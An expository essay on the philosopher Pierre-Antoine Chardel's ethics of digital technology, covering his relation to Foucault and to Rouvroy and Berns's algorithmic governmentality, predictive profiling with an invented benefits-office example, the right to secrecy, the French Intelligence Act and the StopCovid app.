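# Pierre-Antoine Chardel on algorithmic governmentality, transparency and the ethics of AI

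## Who is Pierre-Antoine Chardel, and what does he take from Foucault?

Pierre-Antoine Chardel (born 1971) is a French philosopher and sociologist who works on the ethics of digital technology. He asks what happens to people, and to democratic life, when states and companies can record most of what a person does and software acts on those records. He rejects the idea that a person is the sum of their digital traces, the records people leave, knowingly or not, when they use digital devices and services. He also defends secrecy and thinks citizens should learn to read data as critically as texts. His concerns are close to those of the theory of algorithmic governmentality, which Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns, two scholars in Belgium, developed from the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984).

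### Career and books

Chardel holds a doctorate in philosophy and social sciences from the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a Paris graduate school, and a PhD from Laval University in Canada. The national council that vets candidates for French professorships has qualified him in philosophy, sociology, and the history of science and technology, according to Sciences Po médialab's *Pierre-Antoine Chardel*, a profile from his time as a guest researcher there. He is a professor at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School and a researcher at the Laboratoire d'Anthropologie Politique, which EHESS runs jointly with the national research centre CNRS. He also directs a doctoral seminar on research ethics at Paris-Saclay and co-directs a seminar at EHESS on the "socio-philosophy of the present time", according to Philosophy World Democracy's *Pierre-Antoine Chardel*. Earlier he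 co-founded his institute's research chair on personal information, according to Éditions Loco's *Pierre-Antoine Chardel*, a publisher's biography.

His books of the past decade begin with *Datalogie* (2016), a collection on the forms and imagery of the digital world that he edited with the graphic designer Olaf Avenati. In the Ouishare interview *Understanding our digital environment is the very condition of our freedom*, Chardel recalls that students in a programme he and Avenati taught together built a tool to show in real time which companies were exploiting a user's data.

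Two books followed in 2019. *Les identités numériques en tension* (Khatchatourov, Chardel and colleagues, 2019) examines how digital systems both widen and narrow people's room to define who they are. Armen Khatchatourov, who trained in engineering as well as the humanities, wrote the central chapter of about a hundred pages. Chardel's own chapter, on identity as a question of ethics, is about twenty pages long. Readers can easily credit Chardel with arguments that belong to Khatchatourov. The other book, *Transition industrielle et organisations émergentes*, deals with ethics in changing industries and new kinds of organisation.

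In *L'empire du signal*, Chardel (2020) used theories of writing to understand screens. *Corps connectés* (2022) concerns the connected body. In *Socio-philosophie des technologies numériques*, Chardel (2022) argued that free will, responsibility and autonomy are lived experiences, and that ethics goes wrong when it treats them as abstract principles. *Vertigineux réseaux* (Chardel and Martin, 2025) brings together writers from several disciplines on social networks and their effects on political life. According to its prologue, *Réseaux et tuyaux* (Denis, Hafsi and colleagues, 2025), the book grew out of a meeting in Versailles in November 2022, a few days after ChatGPT appeared. Chardel's chapter, written with Jessica Yi Yan Wong, concerns citizens who face authoritarian governments. The networks that let a government watch these citizens also let them organise, and let exiles carry dissenting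 voices across borders.

His shorter pieces are more topical. TIB, the German national library of science and technology, lists several articles from 2020 against StopCovid, the French government's contact-tracing app. It also lists a 2023 article on ChatGPT and Socrates for the magazine *Esprit*, and another from that year on relations between citizens and the administration when public services go online.

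### Socio-philosophy

Chardel calls his approach socio-philosophy. He asks philosophical questions about a technology within the social, economic and cultural settings where people use it. In the I'MTech interview *Sociology and philosophy combine to offer a better understanding of the digital*, he says, for example, that artificial intelligence raises different issues in a chatbot than in a personal assistance robot. He doesn't elaborate, but someone who consults a chatbot may wonder whether the answer is true and who keeps the conversation. An assistance robot may work in a frail person's home, watch them eat and wash, and replace a human carer. A philosopher who asked only whether "AI" respects autonomy would miss most of these issues.

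Under this plan, sociologists contribute field studies of how people and machines interact in a particular place. Philosophers ask what kind of life those interactions produce over the medium and long term, and whether they enrich or weaken shared life. Chardel's treatment of burn-out shows how the two can fit together. He takes a condition that sociologists can observe in the workplace, reads it as evidence of a world that keeps people constantly mobilised, and asks, as an ethical question, how to care for people amid so many digital interactions.

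He also wants the method to correct for the habits of the philosopher's own culture. He told I'MTech that people in the former East Germany approach privacy very differently from North Americans, who have not lived under a totalitarian regime. He added that the Japanese often see robots differently from Westerners because Buddhist and Shinto traditions allow that an object may have a soul. Chardel offers no survey or fieldwork to support these examples. They make it plausible that one ethical code will not suit every setting, but they do not show how far attitudes diverge or whether history and religion explain the difference.

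Chardel openly distrusts philosophical systems, so he presents many of his positions as questions: can people be reduced to the data they produce, and what can anyone really learn from the traces they leave? The foreword he and Virginie Martin wrote for their 2025 collection consists largely of questions, including whether the alarm over platforms and AI is justified or amounts to a "moral panic". Readers who want a theory of how digital power works have to look elsewhere, and they usually start with Foucault.

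### Foucault's forms of power

Foucault studied how power works in practice, in prisons, clinics and offices as much as in parliaments. He distinguished several forms of it.

Sovereign power is the ruler's right to take life or let live, and rulers exercise it through law, seizure and punishment. Foucault opened *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with the execution of Robert-François Damiens, who had attacked Louis XV. The French crown had him torn apart in public in 1757, which displayed the king's strength to the crowd.

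Discipline works on individuals through training, timetables and inspection until they correct themselves. Foucault's model was the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. Its cells form a ring around a central watchtower. The prisoners cannot tell when a guard is looking, so they behave as if one always is. Foucault found the same mechanism in schools, barracks and factories.

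Biopower is power over the life of a whole population, including its birth rates, death rates and the spread of disease. Foucault gives the example of smallpox inoculation. Eighteenth-century officials compared the risk of death with and without it, by age and place, and then tried to lower the overall death rate, a calculation in which no single patient mattered much.

Governmentality is Foucault's name for the ways the state and others steer people's conduct, through knowledge and techniques as well as law. He introduced the word in lectures in 1978, where he discussed grain shortages in eighteenth-century France. Officials had long capped prices and forbidden hoarding. Reformers lifted many of these controls because they expected higher prices to draw in imports and persuade farmers to sow more. The reformers used merchants' and farmers' own interests to govern them, which required knowing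 how markets behave.

Foucault warned against reading these forms as a sequence in which each one replaces the last. A modern state has courts, schools and vaccination campaigns at the same time.

### The confessing animal

Chardel takes the phrase "a confessing animal" from another line of Foucault's work, the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), where Foucault wrote that Western man had become one. In 1215 the Catholic Church required believers to confess at least once a year. Foucault argued that over the following centuries the practice spread from the priest to the doctor, the judge, the teacher and the lover, until people came to feel that the truth about themselves was hidden inside them and needed to come out, and that telling it was a release. He thought they had stopped noticing the power held by the listener, who interprets what they say, judges it, and forgives or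 treats them.

Chardel applies this idea to the present. He told I'MTech that we now live in societies where all our activities could be tracked, and that we take part in this exposure voluntarily. He then discussed the right to be forgotten and the need for secrecy.

The comparison with confession fits some digital habits better than others. A person who posts about a divorce or an illness does something close to what Foucault described, because they speak about themselves to an audience that responds, and they may feel freer for it. The comparison does not cover a phone that logs its owner's location. Confession, in Foucault's account, needs a speaker, and here the owner says nothing and may not know that the log exists. Chardel himself points to this kind of recording in Ouishare, where he remarks that "our data and our bodies speak for us".

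Chardel is also linked to Foucault by the term subjectivation, the process by which someone becomes a subject, able to give an account of themselves and to act. Foucault did much to popularise the term in French philosophy, and Chardel uses it constantly, for instance when he asks what becomes of a person who keeps several identities on different networks. He seldom uses it to analyse techniques of government, as Foucault did. He is more interested in whether people can still reinvent themselves while digital memory fixes an image of who they were.

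### Algorithmic governmentality, and how far Chardel uses it

Algorithmic governmentality is Rouvroy and Berns's term for steering behaviour by automatically collecting data, finding correlations in them and acting on the resulting predictions. They set out the idea in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), published in the French journal *Réseaux*. Rouvroy came to it from legal research on genetic testing, where she had studied how predictions about a person's health might affect their chances of getting work or insurance.

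Rouvroy places algorithmic governmentality after sovereignty, discipline and biopower in Foucault's series. In *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde* (2016), she writes that it succeeds them "in a way", without completely replacing them. At a border, for example, an agency may use a statistical profile to choose which travellers to stop, but officers still search them under the law, and a court may still send them to prison. Rouvroy thinks the new elements are the kind of knowledge involved, the way power acts on it, and how little the process needs people to reflect or internalise a norm.

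There is little evidence that Chardel is a follower of the theory of algorithmic governmentality, although his subject matter overlaps heavily with it. He neither uses the term nor cites Rouvroy in his interviews with I'MTech and Ouishare, or in OVE's essay *The eroded trust of the flow society*, where he discusses recommendation algorithms, the exploitation of personal data and the weakening of free will, topics where a citation would have been natural. TIB's list has roughly one hundred entries, some of them duplicates, and none has Rouvroy's name or the term in its title, while Derrida, Levinas and Bauman all appear. He may still refer to her or the theory in the body of a book or article, but the titles and interviews indicate that he has not organised his work around the concept.

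Chardel's closest connection to Foucault is through his co-author Khatchatourov. In his preface to the book by Khatchatourov and colleagues, the philosopher Bernard Reber explains that Khatchatourov sees older modes of governmentality giving way to "algorithmic" governance, and therefore replaces the idea of autonomy with "modulated autonomy". Reber also credits Khatchatourov with the book's use of Foucault and, even more, of Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher who described "societies of control". In the last chapter, Chardel helped question the American philosopher Andrew Feenberg about this idea. Feenberg resisted it because he regards the society of control as a continuation, by new means, of the conformist society that Herbert Marcuse had already criticised.

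Rouvroy and Berns's theory is therefore best read alongside Chardel's work. It explains in detail how automated prediction governs people, while Chardel mostly describes what living with it is like. Even where their views agree with his, that does not mean he makes the same arguments.

### The thinkers he does cite

Chardel's main influence is Zygmunt Bauman (1925–2017), the Polish-British sociologist who called present-day society "liquid" because jobs, relationships and identities no longer keep their shape for long. The reviewer of *L'empire du signal* for Revue Politique et Parlementaire says the book follows Bauman and notes that Chardel had already written a study of him. Chardel also cites Bauman in OVE for the claim that human commitments collapse without trust.

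Chardel takes from Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher of ethics, the idea that another person always disturbs us. In Ouishare, he argues that the risk of being disturbed is what makes a face-to-face meeting rich, and that communication over networks loses both the risk and the richness.

A 2024 article on technoscience, religiosity and democracy starts from Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of writing and deconstruction. The reviewer of *L'empire du signal* also counts him among the influences on that book.

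Chardel's link to Paul Ricoeur is less clear. Ricoeur worked in hermeneutics, the theory and practice of interpreting texts, actions and signs in their context. He distinguished identity as staying the same, as a fingerprint does, from identity as remaining oneself through change, as a person does in keeping a promise. He held that people join the two by telling the story of their lives. Reber attributes the use of this distinction to Khatchatourov, but Chardel's chapter in his 2019 book with Khatchatourov has a section on "narrative identities", Ricoeur's term. In the same chapter, Chardel draws on Henri Bergson, a French philosopher who saw change as the basic fact of conscious life, to argue that a system may recognise a body by its biological features while the person keeps changing.

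## How does predictive profiling govern people, and what does Chardel say it does to them?

Profiling means assigning a person to a statistical category to predict or influence what they will do. A bank profiles a loan applicant when it prices the loan using the repayment records of similar people. Rouvroy and Berns divide automated profiling into three steps: collecting data, finding correlations, and acting on the resulting profiles. In practice the steps overlap, which Rouvroy and Berns think makes them more effective.

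### From trace to action

Predictive profiling starts with collecting data. Governments gather records for security and to control spending, companies gather them to sell things, and people post freely about themselves. Much of this data goes into storage before anyone has decided what to do with it. Rouvroy and Berns write that people abandon such data more than they hand it over. Someone who buys a train ticket leaves a record of the journey without thinking about it, so they have no theft to protest against, but they have hardly consented either.

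Storing data also strips away its circumstances. The record shows a trip to Lyon on a Tuesday but not that the traveller was going to a funeral. In *Re-Imagining a 'We' Beyond the Gathering of Reductions* (Rouvroy, Athanasiadou and Klumbyté, 2022), Rouvroy argues that this suits companies, because meaning ties data to its context and they want signals they can move quickly and correlate with others.

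The second step is the search for correlations. A traditional statistician starts with a hypothesis, for instance that night-shift workers have more accidents, and collects figures to test it. Data-mining software searches a mass of mixed records and returns whatever patterns it finds, with little human choice about what is relevant, so the patterns look objective. Rouvroy and Berns object to correlations when people forget that a correlation is not a cause, or that acting on a pattern can help to produce it. They also think politics should sometimes refuse to act on correlations alone, as in insurance. If an insurer could price every customer's risk exactly, customers would no longer share one another's risks, and sharing risks is the point of insurance.

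In the third step, an organisation matches a person to a profile and acts on the prediction. It may grant credit, set a premium, recommend a purchase or decide on an operation. Rouvroy and Berns expect organisations to act increasingly on people's surroundings. Designers would rarely need to forbid anything, because they would arrange the available options to make disobedience unlikely.

Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with a flight from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller looks it up three days before departure and sees a price of €180. She checks other sites, returns half an hour later and finds the ticket now costs €230, because the airline's software has classed her as a "captive traveller" who needs the seat. If she switches to another computer, the price is €180 again. The airline counts on the increase to make her buy before she has thought about it. They name no airline and report no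 test, so the example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it was.

### An invented example: 10,000 benefit claimants

Suppose a benefits office pays 10,000 claimants and has overpaid 200 of them. Its software finds that past overpayments correlated with recent changes of address and forms filed late at night. The office builds a profile from these and other patterns, which flags 600 people.

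| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,320 | 9,400 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The profile is useful to the office because one in five flagged claimants was overpaid, compared with one in fifty claimants overall. Inspectors who work through the list will therefore find ten times as many overpayments per hundred files as inspectors who pick files at random. But 480 of the 600 flags, or 80%, are wrong, and the profile misses 80 overpaid claimants. The office could truthfully report that it had classified 94.4% of claimants correctly, although it would have classified 98% correctly if it had flagged nobody.

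Suppose one flagged claimant, Marie, has just left her husband, which explains her new address, and fills in forms once her children are asleep. The one-in-five figure describes her group and doesn't show whether Marie herself received too much. If she did, the flag doesn't show whether she hid income, misread a question, or reported a new job that a clerk took three months to enter. An official can find out only by reading her file and asking her. If the office does that before it acts, a false flag takes up about an hour of her time, but if it stops her payments first, she may miss her rent, and so may many of the other 479.

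Rouvroy and Berns explain why an office might accept so many false flags. When it is trying to prevent fraud, crime or terrorism, it screens people as a doctor screens for a disease. It wants to catch every real case, so it does not count false alarms as failures. Rouvroy and Berns add that each mistake becomes new data for refining the profile, but this is true only of mistakes the office discovers. Nobody opens the files of the 80 overpaid claimants whom the profile missed, so an office that updates its profile only from its own inspections may go on missing the same kinds of people.

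### Bypassing the person

Rouvroy and Berns's central claim is that this way of governing bypasses people's capacity to reflect. Governments publish laws before enforcing them, so people can read them, argue about them, and break them if they accept the risk of punishment. Marie cannot argue with a rule that nobody stated. The office combined fragments of her life, each too small to mean anything by itself, with fragments from thousands of other people, and acted on the result without asking her to explain herself.

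Rouvroy and Berns worry that occasions for subjectivation are becoming rarer. They deny that anyone is reducible to a network of data, and they think social media may even produce "hyper-subjects", people absorbed in presenting themselves. But each person also has a "statistical double", the bundle of correlations on which offices and companies act, and has no relationship with it. Rouvroy and Berns think the double is too remote for the person to recognise or resist, and that this is a deeper problem than the common privacy complaint that someone has taken what belongs to them.

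They therefore argue that algorithmic governmentality targets relations, a point Berns later developed in his own work. A piece of data links two things, such as a claimant and an address, and a profile connects many such links. The office then changes another relation, between having moved recently and being paid on time, without ever having to form a view of Marie as a person.

Rouvroy and Berns take from Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, the idea that people become individuals through relations between things that do not fit together, which leaves room for failure and surprise. They fear that software removes this room by using every deviation to improve its model. This is the most speculative part of their theory. They argue from philosophy alone, and it would take long studies of people who live under profiling to show whether those people change less.

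### Chardel on traces and memory

Like Rouvroy and Berns, Chardel denies that people can be reduced to their digital traces. But in Rouvroy and Berns's account, this false reduction still affects people, because the office can stop Marie's payments whether or not her records capture who she is.

Chardel also worries that digital "hyper-memory", as he called it in I'MTech, freezes the picture of a person. This can happen even with the profiles Rouvroy and Berns describe, which change in real time, because an updated profile can still draw on old records. The office might recalculate Marie's score every night and still include an error she made on a form at nineteen.

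*Digital regimes of identity management*, Khatchatourov's chapter in the 2019 book, attributes the tendency to record everything to the ease of recording and cheaper storage. Chardel is more interested in what people lose when nothing disappears. In the preface to the book by Khatchatourov and colleagues, Reber sums up Chardel's view that identity is full of gaps, and that people keep rebuilding it partly because they don't remember everything. If this is right, a complete archive of someone's life would be misleading even if every entry were accurate, because it would preserve things the person had left behind as permanently as everything else.

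### The body that speaks for the person

Chardel's chapter in *Digital Identities in Tension* (2019, in English), by Khatchatourov, Chardel and colleagues, extends the argument from files to bodies. He had already argued with the political scientist Gabriel Périès in 2009 that our bodies speak for us, and here he applies that point to identification technology. He says profiling devices "signify" for us at a distance, without our having to speak. A camera that recognises a face at a station entrance establishes who has arrived, and perhaps whom they meet, without the traveller saying anything.

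He also asks why people put up with this. Old police photographs, with a suspect's head held still for measurement, make it obvious that someone is treating a human being as an object. This is harder to notice with a fingerprint reader on an office door, because the user sees only a small interface and gets in faster. Chardel thinks people reflect less on a technology the more they value its comfort, and that words such as "smart" and "cloud" dull their attention further. People are also unlikely to question a machine that makes them feel powerless, and here Chardel borrows from the German philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote of the "Promethean shame" people feel when their own machines seem to outdo them.

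This account of comfort is plausible, but Chardel supports it only with a general remark about what users say in conversations about biometrics. Some of these users may have weighed the risk and accepted it.

According to *The ethical challenges of digital identity*, an article in The Conversation based on the 2019 book, asking for consent does not solve the problem because people face more requests than they can consider and sensors collect data without their noticing. Each click on "accept" or "refuse" also leads users, according to the article, to see themselves a little more as managers of their own data, responsible for weighing benefits and drawbacks, although their control is largely an illusion. Meanwhile, governments and companies try to describe them completely, as a long list of attributes.

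### Identity as something told and recognised

Chardel contrasts the list of attributes with an identity that a person expresses and that others recognise. The French title of his chapter, *L'identité comme enjeu de contrainte et de reconnaissance* (Chardel, 2019), presents identity as a matter of both constraint and recognition. French speakers use *reconnaissance* both when a camera matches a face and when a community accepts someone as a member. A community can accept that someone has changed, while a camera needs stable features.

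Chardel's interest in narrative identities is relevant to cases like Marie's. If her record lists "Changed address in March" and she tells an official "I left my husband in March and am starting again", she adds why she moved and what she is trying to do now, which can change how the official understands the entry. The official may still decide that she is lying, and a narrative view of identity does not require anyone to believe every story. An office with 10,000 claimants also needs records as well as conversations. But the narrative view gives the office a reason to hear claimants before it decides what their records mean.

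In the same chapter, Chardel says he wants to judge technologies without appealing to an "authentic" human being or a fixed human nature. He therefore has to show that profiling leaves people less room to become someone else. He cannot argue that it misses their true self, which would be a stronger claim and harder to defend.

### Chinese social credit

Chardel has also written on Chinese social credit. *Crédit social. Spécificité chinoise ou processus de modernisation* (2020) criticises the media for turning a few isolated facts and initiatives into a vast plan to control all behaviour. China has no single national score for every citizen, although many Western readers imagine one that rises and falls with everything a person does. Even financial credit rating has a complicated history there. According to *Le système de crédit social en Chine*, the central bank first encouraged private companies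 to rate borrowers with big data, the best known service being Alibaba group's Sesame Credit. It then gave a national licence to a newly created company, Baihang.

Even so, the official ambitions extend to economic, legal and moral conduct. *From Datafication to Data State* (2021) uses the term "human data" for personal data combined with other sources to learn what people say, do, think and feel.

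In their introduction to *Vertigineux réseaux*, Chardel and Martin come close to the popular image of a single master score. Presenting a chapter by Elsa Godart, they write that with one word too many you lose points and credibility. They are describing connected societies in general, and the remark is fair as a point about online reputation, but it would mislead as a description of China. Chardel's worry about frozen identities applies even without a master score, because being listed for an unpaid debt can affect someone for years after they have paid it, in China or anywhere else.

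### Does prediction have to work?

Rouvroy and Berns sometimes write as if profiling worked almost perfectly, with profiles that could fit an individual with complete efficiency and a statistical norm that seems to make disobedience impossible. As the benefits office shows, a profile can be useful and still fall far short of this. It may also have effects that nobody intended. Claimants who hear that a new address triggers an inspection may stop reporting their moves, which would make the office's records worse. Caseworkers tired of false alarms may close flagged files unread. Rouvroy and Berns know that designers and users shape these systems, but they say early in their article that they will focus elsewhere. This is a serious omission, because in many offices a flag's effect on a claimant depends on the caseworkers' habits.

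The objection about accuracy is weaker. Rouvroy and Berns's argument requires that organisations act on profiles, and organisations act on bad profiles too. The 480 people whom the office wrongly flagged are the clearest victims in the example. Chardel's argument depends even less on accuracy, because he objects to devices that signify in a person's place, whether their guesses are right or wrong.

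Chardel is more vulnerable to the point about unintended effects. He warns that facial recognition makes permanent identification possible, but says little about how often such systems fail or how their operators use them. His best reply would draw on his own method, in which sociologists observe what people do with a technology in a particular place. In their introduction, Chardel and Martin also reject technological determinism and say that practices can always vary, for better or worse. They apply this to online hatred, which existed before social networks but spreads with their help. To answer Rouvroy and Berns's critics this way, Chardel would need field studies of profiling itself, but the chapter on identity draws on philosophers, everyday devices and Spike Jonze's film *Her*, in which people grow close to a talking computer system.

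### Feenberg's case for resistance

Andrew Feenberg is less pessimistic. In *The Internet and the End of Dystopia* (2017), he argued that the internet has elements of both utopia and dystopia but fits neither description, and that its real novelty is its effect on public debate. He went further in an interview for *Esprit*, *Capacités d'agir à l'ère numérique* (Feenberg, Khatchatourov and Chardel, 2020), arguing that the internet and social networks make possible new forms of resistance to technological capitalism. The notes to the interview cite Rouvroy and Berns's 2013 article, so Chardel had at least encountered their theory by then, although the reference may have come from Khatchatourov or Feenberg.

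*Wait a minute, dystopia has not arrived yet*, Khatchatourov and Chardel's earlier interview with Feenberg, discusses how Uber treats its drivers outside the usual framework of employment. It presents this as part of a wider tendency of technological systems to separate people from one another. In some countries, the drivers nevertheless went to court to win recognition as employees.

Chardel can accept most of this. In the introduction to *Vertigineux réseaux*, he and Martin describe networks as ambivalent, bringing people together as much as they separate them. His chapter with Wong goes further and treats online protest as a source of new forms of subjectivity. Protesters who live far apart find new ways of being together that mix distance and closeness. The technology that fixes a person's image in a file can thus also help that person become a political actor. The Conversation article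 also presents users' practices as a source of hope, and Khatchatourov looks for subtle ways of diverting power rather than confronting it head-on.

Profiling is still harder to resist than an employer or a government. Uber drivers know that they drive for Uber, can find one another, and have a company to sue, whereas the 600 flagged claimants do not know that there is a list. Rouvroy and Berns point out that people can usually see the information an organisation holds about them individually, but rarely the knowledge it has built at the level of the profile. Without that knowledge, Marie will see her letter as bad luck that affects only her. Feenberg could answer that networks help with this too. If she posts about the letter in a claimants' group and forty others reply that they also moved house in the spring, they have found part of the profile and can contest it together.

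## Why does Chardel object to the demand for total transparency?

Marie can't post about her letter to find other claimants without also telling strangers, and the company that runs the network, that she has left her husband. People give up privacy in this way every day, usually for much smaller benefits, and Chardel's objection to transparency starts from these exchanges.

In his 2018 interview with I'MTech, Chardel moves from the remark about the confessing animal to asking what the right to be forgotten, and secrecy itself, can still mean if technology can track most of what people do and they take part willingly. That right lets people in the European Union have some personal data erased. It may help someone whose name still brings up an old newspaper story, but it does less for someone who produces new data every morning by switching on a phone.

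His target is the transparency of persons, meaning the exposure of individuals' lives to states, companies or other people.

### Voluntary exposure

Chardel (2017), in *Réseaux sociaux*, describes two posters from the protests against Edvige, a French police database of 2008 that the government withdrew within months. One warned passers-by that they risked ending up on file just for reading it. The other read, "We shout about EDVIGE, but we're all on Facebook!" Chardel finds it paradoxical that people praise the autonomy that phones and networks give them while warning about being traced.

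The paradox is weaker than the poster suggests. A protester can want her friends to know that she is going to a demonstration and still object to the police knowing, because the police can arrest her. "Voluntary" also covers very different situations, from choosing to post holiday photographs to having little choice but to use an app because one's bank works only through it. Chardel, Harvey and Volat partly concede this in *The French Intelligence Act* (2016) when they call personal devices necessities of existence. But they also ask whether the public surrenders its freedoms "willingly, albeit unconsciously", and it is hard to see how anyone could willingly surrender a freedom without being aware of it.

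### What a right to secrecy is

A right to secrecy is a person's claim to keep parts of their life unknown without having to justify it. Chardel and Khatchatourov wrote about this right in *Identité, différence et droit au secret à l'ère numérique*, published in 2020 in the French philosophy journal *Rue Descartes*, in an issue on the politics of secrecy. The title links secrecy to identity and difference, so the idea probably comes from Derrida.

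Labrecque and Lemieux begin *Pouvoirs et impouvoirs du secret* with a passage in which Derrida explains that a secret is more than information someone hides. Other people are secret because they are other. Nobody can live another person's life from the inside, however much that person tells them. Derrida adds that there is "perhaps" an ethical and political duty to respect this secrecy, and "a certain right to a certain secret". He thinks a totalitarian tendency appears as soon as this respect is lost.

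People need a right to secrecy even if they are secret by nature and no camera can make them transparent, because surveillance can still destroy respect for that secrecy. For example, a man who is beginning to doubt his religion might read about it at night, skip a few services and say nothing to his family. He hasn't decided whether to leave, so he isn't hiding a decision. Software with access to his searches and location may nevertheless predict that he will leave, and if advertisements for a support group for former believers appear on the family computer, his relatives will treat the matter as settled. A right to secrecy would give him time to find out what he thinks, which fits Chardel's view that people must be able to reinvent themselves. The right would apply even if the prediction turned out to be correct.

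*Deconstruction as the Thinking of Secret* (2025) also connects secrecy in Derrida with responsibility, pointing out that people have to judge what to disclose, when and to whom. The man's devices make that judgement impossible if they disclose his doubts before he has decided whom to tell.

### Data protection and "nothing to hide"

Data protection law regulates how organisations collect, store, use and share personal information. If the company that runs the search engine has stated its purposes, obtained the man's consent and kept his searches safe from hackers, it has met many of its legal duties, but it still knows about his doubts. A right to secrecy raises the question of whether the company should have the record in the first place. Data protection and a right to secrecy overlap, since European law also requires organisations to collect no more than they need. But what they need depends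 on the purpose, which the organisation usually chooses.

Khatchatourov sees a further danger in legal definitions. In the preface to the book by Khatchatourov and colleagues, Reber reports Khatchatourov's worry that "overdetermining" the private domain, as laws and commercial practices change, can strengthen surveillance. For example, a list of protected data might include religious belief but not the hour at which someone reads, and a company might treat everything outside the list as free to use.

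Chardel and colleagues reject the common argument that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear. They cite Edward Snowden, the American contractor who revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. He compared giving up privacy because you have nothing to hide with giving up free speech because you have nothing to say. They also cite the journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who warned that anyone who searches for something to hold against a person will always find it. Manach's point is more practical because it concerns the searcher's motives, which an innocent person cannot control. The argument also assumes that secrecy conceals guilt, but the doubting man has done nothing wrong.

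### The French Intelligence Act

Chardel had already written about state surveillance in *Politiques sécuritaires et surveillance numérique*, a collection he edited in 2014. He and his colleagues draw on his opening essay to explain why people accept surveillance. On this account, people go along with the state's decisions partly because they feel powerless in the economy, and when the state does little about their social insecurity, they ask it for another kind of security.

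He could test this on the Intelligence Act, which the French parliament passed in 2015, a few months after the attacks on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket in Paris. The Act lets the prime minister order telephone and internet companies to run algorithms on their customers' connection data, the record of who contacted whom and when. The algorithms look for patterns that suggest a terrorist threat, and officials may identify a customer only once a threat appears. Critics called these systems "black boxes".

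Chardel, Harvey and Volat make three main objections. The Act defines threats so vaguely that a government could use it against lawful protest. It also concentrates power in the prime minister and gives judges only an advisory role. Chardel and his co-authors quote the antiterrorism judge Marc Trévidic, who found "a total absence of control in this law". Finally, the Act assumes that people are predictable, although someone may plan an attack without leaving any detectable sign. Here they borrow Rouvroy's phrase "fantasy of control over all potentialities". Chardel was therefore citing Rouvroy by 2016, but he and his co-authors did not build their analysis on her theory.

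The polling evidence doesn't fully support Chardel and his co-authors' claim of "docile acceptance" among the public. In an April 2015 poll, 63% of French respondents favoured the law, while 72% had never heard of it or didn't understand it. The figures are better evidence of ignorance than of docility, and a frightened, poorly informed public might have objected if someone had explained the black boxes.

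They also overstate some of the law's effects. They ask why France needs to decrypt every communication in the country, although the black-box provision they quote concerns connection data, not the content of messages. Their claim that the services escape legal oversight goes too far, because the Act set up a commission to advise the prime minister on surveillance requests and gave people a way to complain to France's highest administrative court. The legal scholar Wanda Mastor wrote *The French Intelligence Act* to dispel the comparison with the American PATRIOT Act and the charge of mass surveillance, and she regards the legislation as essential in principle.

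Other critics nevertheless support part of Chardel's case. La Quadrature du Net's *Patching the French Intelligence Bill*, a brief by a French digital rights group, points out that connection data can easily identify people and objects that outsiders cannot inspect the algorithms. Tréguer (2017), in *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox*, found that the Snowden controversy ended in France with detailed rules that authorise large-scale surveillance. The state kept its powers but became more open about them. Chardel, Harvey and Volat had similarly complained that the government now meant to do openly what its services had long done unofficially.

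### StopCovid

Chardel's other public campaign concerned StopCovid, the contact-tracing app that the French government launched on 2 June 2020. TIB lists one piece whose title calls the app "ineffective" and "threatening for democracy", and another that calls offering a technical solution to a non-technical problem counter-productive.

Loveluck (2020) explains in *L'application StopCovid* that the app detected nearby users' phones and kept a history of these contacts. Users who tested positive could choose to report it, and the system then alerted the people they had been near. The French human rights league (LDH) notes in *StopCovid outil de traçage liberticide* (2021) that the government insisted on pseudonyms issued by a central server. Germany's app, by contrast, compared contacts on users' own phones. Cédric O, the minister for digital affairs, told the Assemblée nationale that the app's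 only aim was to warn people who had been close to someone infected.

The CNIL, France's data protection authority, accepted the project on conditions. Its president, Marie-Laure Denis, insisted that refusing the app must have no consequences, according to Le Quotidien du médecin's *Le consentement des utilisateurs d'une application de suivi est nécessaire*. She preferred Bluetooth, which registers nearby phones, to tracking people's location. The CNIL's formal opinion of 25 May 2020 allowed the launch. In *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design* (2020), Nadim Kobeissi, Anne Weine and Benjamin Lipp found the opinion's criticism light and accused the app's developers of presenting the opinion as broad approval.

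Few people installed the app, which had 2.8 million downloads by 21 October 2020, about 4% of the population. La Quadrature du Net's *Our Arguments Against the French Contact-Tracing App StopCovid* had warned that at least 60% would have to use it for it to work. That threshold is debatable, since a less popular app might still break some chains of infection, but low uptake limits a contact-tracing app more than most apps because both people in an encounter need it. If users are spread evenly, the app can register only 0.16% of encounters at 4% uptake, compared with 36% at 60% uptake. According to the Conseil scientifique, which advised the government on the epidemic, by October 2020 the app was sending as many alerts in a day as it had in the whole of June and July. This shows that alerts had increased, but also that the app did little in its first two months.

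The government replaced it on 22 October with TousAntiCovid, which reached 36.6 million downloads. Those downloads don't show that contact tracing succeeded, because the new app also held the permits people needed to go out during lockdown and, from 2021, their health passes.

Chardel was therefore right that StopCovid was ineffective. His point about technical solutions also has some support. Denis estimated that at least a quarter of the population had no phone that could run such an app. Chevallier (2020), in *Un nouvel outil numérique*, concluded that the app had little practical value and that administrative, economic and political interests lay behind it.

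The charge that the app threatened democracy is harder to support. Its use was voluntary and 96% of people ignored it, so it was a poor means of control. The Conseil scientifique thought it fully guaranteed privacy and anonymity. There is better evidence for the narrower charge that the public could not tell how the system worked. Cortier (2021), a computer scientist, discussed a safeguard in which several independent servers would shuffle the contacts before passing them to the central server, so that nobody could trace them back to a particular patient. Nobody built this safeguard, yet the CNIL stated in its opinion that such tracing is impossible, and Cortier asked whether the regulator had known the safeguard was missing.

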